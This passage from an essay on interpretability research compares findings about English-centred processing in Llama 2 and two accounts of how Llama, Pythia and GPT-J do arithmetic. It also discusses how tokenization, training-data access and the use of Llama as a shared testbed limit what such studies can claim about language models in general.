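Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic in each language. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because steering changes the output. They concluded that the models make important choices in a space centred on English. They read Wendler and colleagues' work as support for a language-neutral space, although Wendler's team had described their concept space as biased towards English. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) treats the choice between these two accounts as a continuing debate.

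The Llama 2 finding holds for several other models trained mainly on English, but not for models in general. A better general claim is that the middle layers favour languages that were common in training, especially those related to the language of the answer. Researchers could not have reached that claim by studying Llama 2 alone, no matter how many words or model sizes they tested.

### How language models add

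Two studies of arithmetic reached apparently different conclusions on nearly the same models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, focusing on Llama 3 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J.

Nikankin and colleagues found that these models combine many simple rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics". For each of the four basic operations, they took 100 prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that the model answered correctly. They replaced the output of one component with its output for another sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads moved the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs from the middle of the model onwards then produced the answer. When they kept this circuit and replaced everything else with average activations,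 the model retained 96% of a measure based on the correct answer's score.

Only about 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each of the later MLPs were necessary for arithmetic. One neuron in layer 24 was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raised the score of the correct answer, 158, and of several wrong answers. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number, and more of them raised the score of the correct answer than of the wrong ones.

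Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into patterns like these. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the relevant sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other patterns still supported the correct answer. Llama made mistakes because the relevant neurons pushed the correct answer too weakly, not because there were too few of them.

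Kantamneni and Tegmark instead found what they described as an algorithm. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix C multiplied by nine values:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with the last two repeated for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value increases steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle, and the position repeats every T numbers. Together, these values form a generalised helix, a shape that moves forward as it turns. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles, as if turning the hands of several clocks. For 47 + 55, this gives the following angles.

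| Period T | Angle for 47 | Angle for 55 | Sum, after removing full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Dividing by 5 leaves 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 198° | 7.2° | It ends in 02 |

The steadily increasing value distinguishes 102 from 2, which has the same four angles.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moved the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then built the helix for the answer, and MLPs 19 to 27 converted it into a score for each number. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running a prompt with a different first number and replacing that number's activation. Substituting the original number's full activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Substituting the helix fitted to that activation raised it by 7.21,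 and substituting a curve made only of powers of the number raised it by 3.09.

The evidence that the models represent numbers as a helix is good, but the evidence for the rest of the algorithm is less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine exactly how the MLPs combine the two helices. The helix for the answer also had less influence on the output in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, perhaps because of Llama's gated MLP. For division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix worked less well than a standard statistical summary of the activations.

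The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels, with the helix containing the information and the heuristics describing how individual neurons use it. For example, a neuron that responds to answers ending in 2 could use the circle with a period of 10, while a neuron that responds to answers between 95 and 110 could use the longest circle and the steadily increasing value. Neither study tested this, but the difference between their conclusions can't be due only to the choice of model, because both used two of the same models.

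### The same sum with different tokens

Both studies depend on how the models divide numbers into tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999. GPT-J has them only up to 361, and Pythia only up to 557. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore used only numbers up to 99, so that every answer fit in one token in all three models. The first LLaMA and Llama 2 instead split every number into separate digits.

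Llama 3 splits "47 + 55 =" into four tokens (47, +, 55 and =) and represents 102 as a single token, so it predicts the whole answer in one step from 1,000 number tokens. Suppose one group of neurons makes every number from 95 to 110 more likely, and another does the same for every number ending in 2. Only 102 is in both groups of numbers. The model can therefore find the answer without first working out the last digit and carrying a 1, so a researcher may find no sign of a carry.

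A model that splits numbers into digits reads the same sum as 4, 7, +, 5, 5 and =, and writes 1, 0 and 2 one after another. The first digit depends on the carry. The tens digits alone add up to 9, so a model that ignored the carry would start with 9, as in 92. The carry from 7 + 5 raises that total to 10, so the correct first digit is 1.

A researcher could test for a carry in this second model by replacing the 7 with a 4. The sum becomes 44 + 55 = 99, and the first digit of the answer should change from 1 to 9. Copying activations between the two prompts could show where the model stores the carry. The second model has no token for 102, so it would have no equivalent at this step of the Llama 3 neurons that make 102 a more likely output. It also has no single token for 47 on which to measure a helix, because it would first have to combine the 4 and the 7.

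Models that split numbers into digits could add the way children learn to on paper, but they could also use heuristics for each digit. Either way, studying Llama 3 with numbers up to 999 makes some mechanisms easy to find and gives others no clear place to appear. Nikankin and colleagues said they might have reached different conclusions on models that treat each digit separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark said Gemma 2 9B, which does this, must use additional steps to combine the digits.

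The convenience of working with single-token numbers therefore shaped both what the studies asked and what they found. Neither study covered sums such as 1,234 + 5,678, in which Llama 3 also has to combine several tokens. Llama 2 and Llama 3 would make a useful comparison because they have similar architectures but split numbers into tokens differently. However, their training data also differ, so tokenization would not be the only possible cause of a different result.

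### Questions that need training data and checkpoints

Model families can also respond differently to training. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's answers and makes similar ones more likely, to improve Qwen 2.5 models at mathematics. Even random rewards raised their scores substantially, but they did little for Llama 3 or OLMo 2. The researchers suspected that the rewards strengthened something Qwen had already learned, such as its habit of working through problems in computer code. The finding is about training rather than a mechanism inside Qwen, but it would have looked general if the researchers had tested only Qwen.

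Outside researchers can't trace that habit to particular texts, because Alibaba, like Meta, hasn't published its training data. Nobody outside Meta can check whether the sum "226 − 68 =" was in Llama 3's training text. Tests on many sums make it unlikely that the model memorised every answer, but they don't show which answers it memorised and which it calculated. Researchers also know roughly how much English text Llama 2 was trained on, but not which texts made "flower" so prominent in its middle layers.

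Nikankin and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model used the heuristics from the beginning or whether they replaced an earlier method. This required copies saved during training, so they used Pythia 6.9B instead of Llama. They started at step 23,000, the earliest copy they tested that did arithmetic well, and analyzed one every 10,000 steps up to the final copy at step 143,000.

Pythia's final heuristics appeared gradually during training. On average, the heuristics that an earlier checkpoint shared with the finished model accounted for 79% of the contribution of all the heuristics in that checkpoint. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of an earlier method that worked without them. These results make it plausible that Llama's heuristics formed in the same way, but Pythia is weaker at arithmetic and learned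 from different data.

Pythia's repeated training runs can also help show whether a head's function is an accident of one run. But the largest model in the runs Trott used has 410 million parameters, and a model that small may not be able to do the task a researcher wants to study.

OLMo is a useful middle option because its models are newer and more capable than Pythia, and its training data and copies saved during training are public. A researcher could find a sum in the training text and check whether the model's answer changed between copies saved before and after the sum appeared. Trott recommends OLMo 2 and Pythia for studies that need this access. Studies of where a mechanism is in a finished model or how its parts interact can still use Llama.

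Researchers can study the effect of new data by training Llama further. Swallow's developers knew what text they added to Llama 2, so other researchers could measure how it changed the model. But this method can't show where Llama's original mechanisms came from.

### Arguments for and against a shared testbed

When many groups study the same weights, they can check and extend each other's results precisely. Ortu and colleagues found that two attention heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, favour facts. In 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues had already found that the same two heads suppress copying. The two groups started with different questions, so their agreement makes both results more convincing. If Ortu's group had used another model, they could only have reported finding similar heads.

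Shared tools also reduce the work. Wendler and colleagues used Nina Panickssery's code for reading Llama 2's intermediate layers. Other studies reuse a published sparse autoencoder or an existing collection of altered Llama models. Because Llama is popular, people have also built derivatives such as Swallow, which researchers can compare with the original models. Dotsinski and colleagues could repeat and extend an earlier study with one H100 GPU and 57 hours of computing for the final results, partly because the models, code and much of the data already existed.

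These advantages help most with developing methods and building a detailed account of one model. They help much less with claims about language models in general, because a hundred studies of Llama 3.1 8B would still describe a single training run. If that run produced an unusual mechanism, the studies might all agree about it and still be wrong about other models. Studies that share tools and prompts could also repeat the same mistake, as when product names in the dataset for GPT-2 contained the answers.

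Trott compares this with cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been overrepresented among study participants. The problem is harder to correct for language models because there is no agreed population to sample from. Companies release models for commercial reasons or particular research aims, not to cover the range of possible designs.

Researchers might not need to generalise from one model to others if automatic methods could quickly find the mechanisms in any new model, because they could then study each model directly. Trott accepts that this would reduce the need to predict what other models contain, but argues that researchers would still need a theory to explain why some mechanisms recur and others don't. Automatic methods would also have to work on every model, and the logit lens was much less useful on Llama 3.1 8B than on GPT-2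 small.

If different networks turned out to have little in common, researchers could instead study only the models that matter most to society. Chris Olah and colleagues considered this option in 2020, but noted that researchers would then have to hope those models stopped changing every year. Llama 3 no longer changes, which makes it a good testbed. But the most capable models are still changing, so a detailed account of Llama 3 helps researchers understand them only if they share its mechanisms.

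Researchers can keep most of the benefits of a shared testbed by doing the detailed work on Llama and checking the result on a second model that differs in the way most likely to make the finding fail. A study of arithmetic should include a model that splits numbers into digits, and a study of multilingual processing should include one trained on a different mix of languages. Mistral 7B would be a poor second model for either study if its only advantage were that existing Llama code runs on it.
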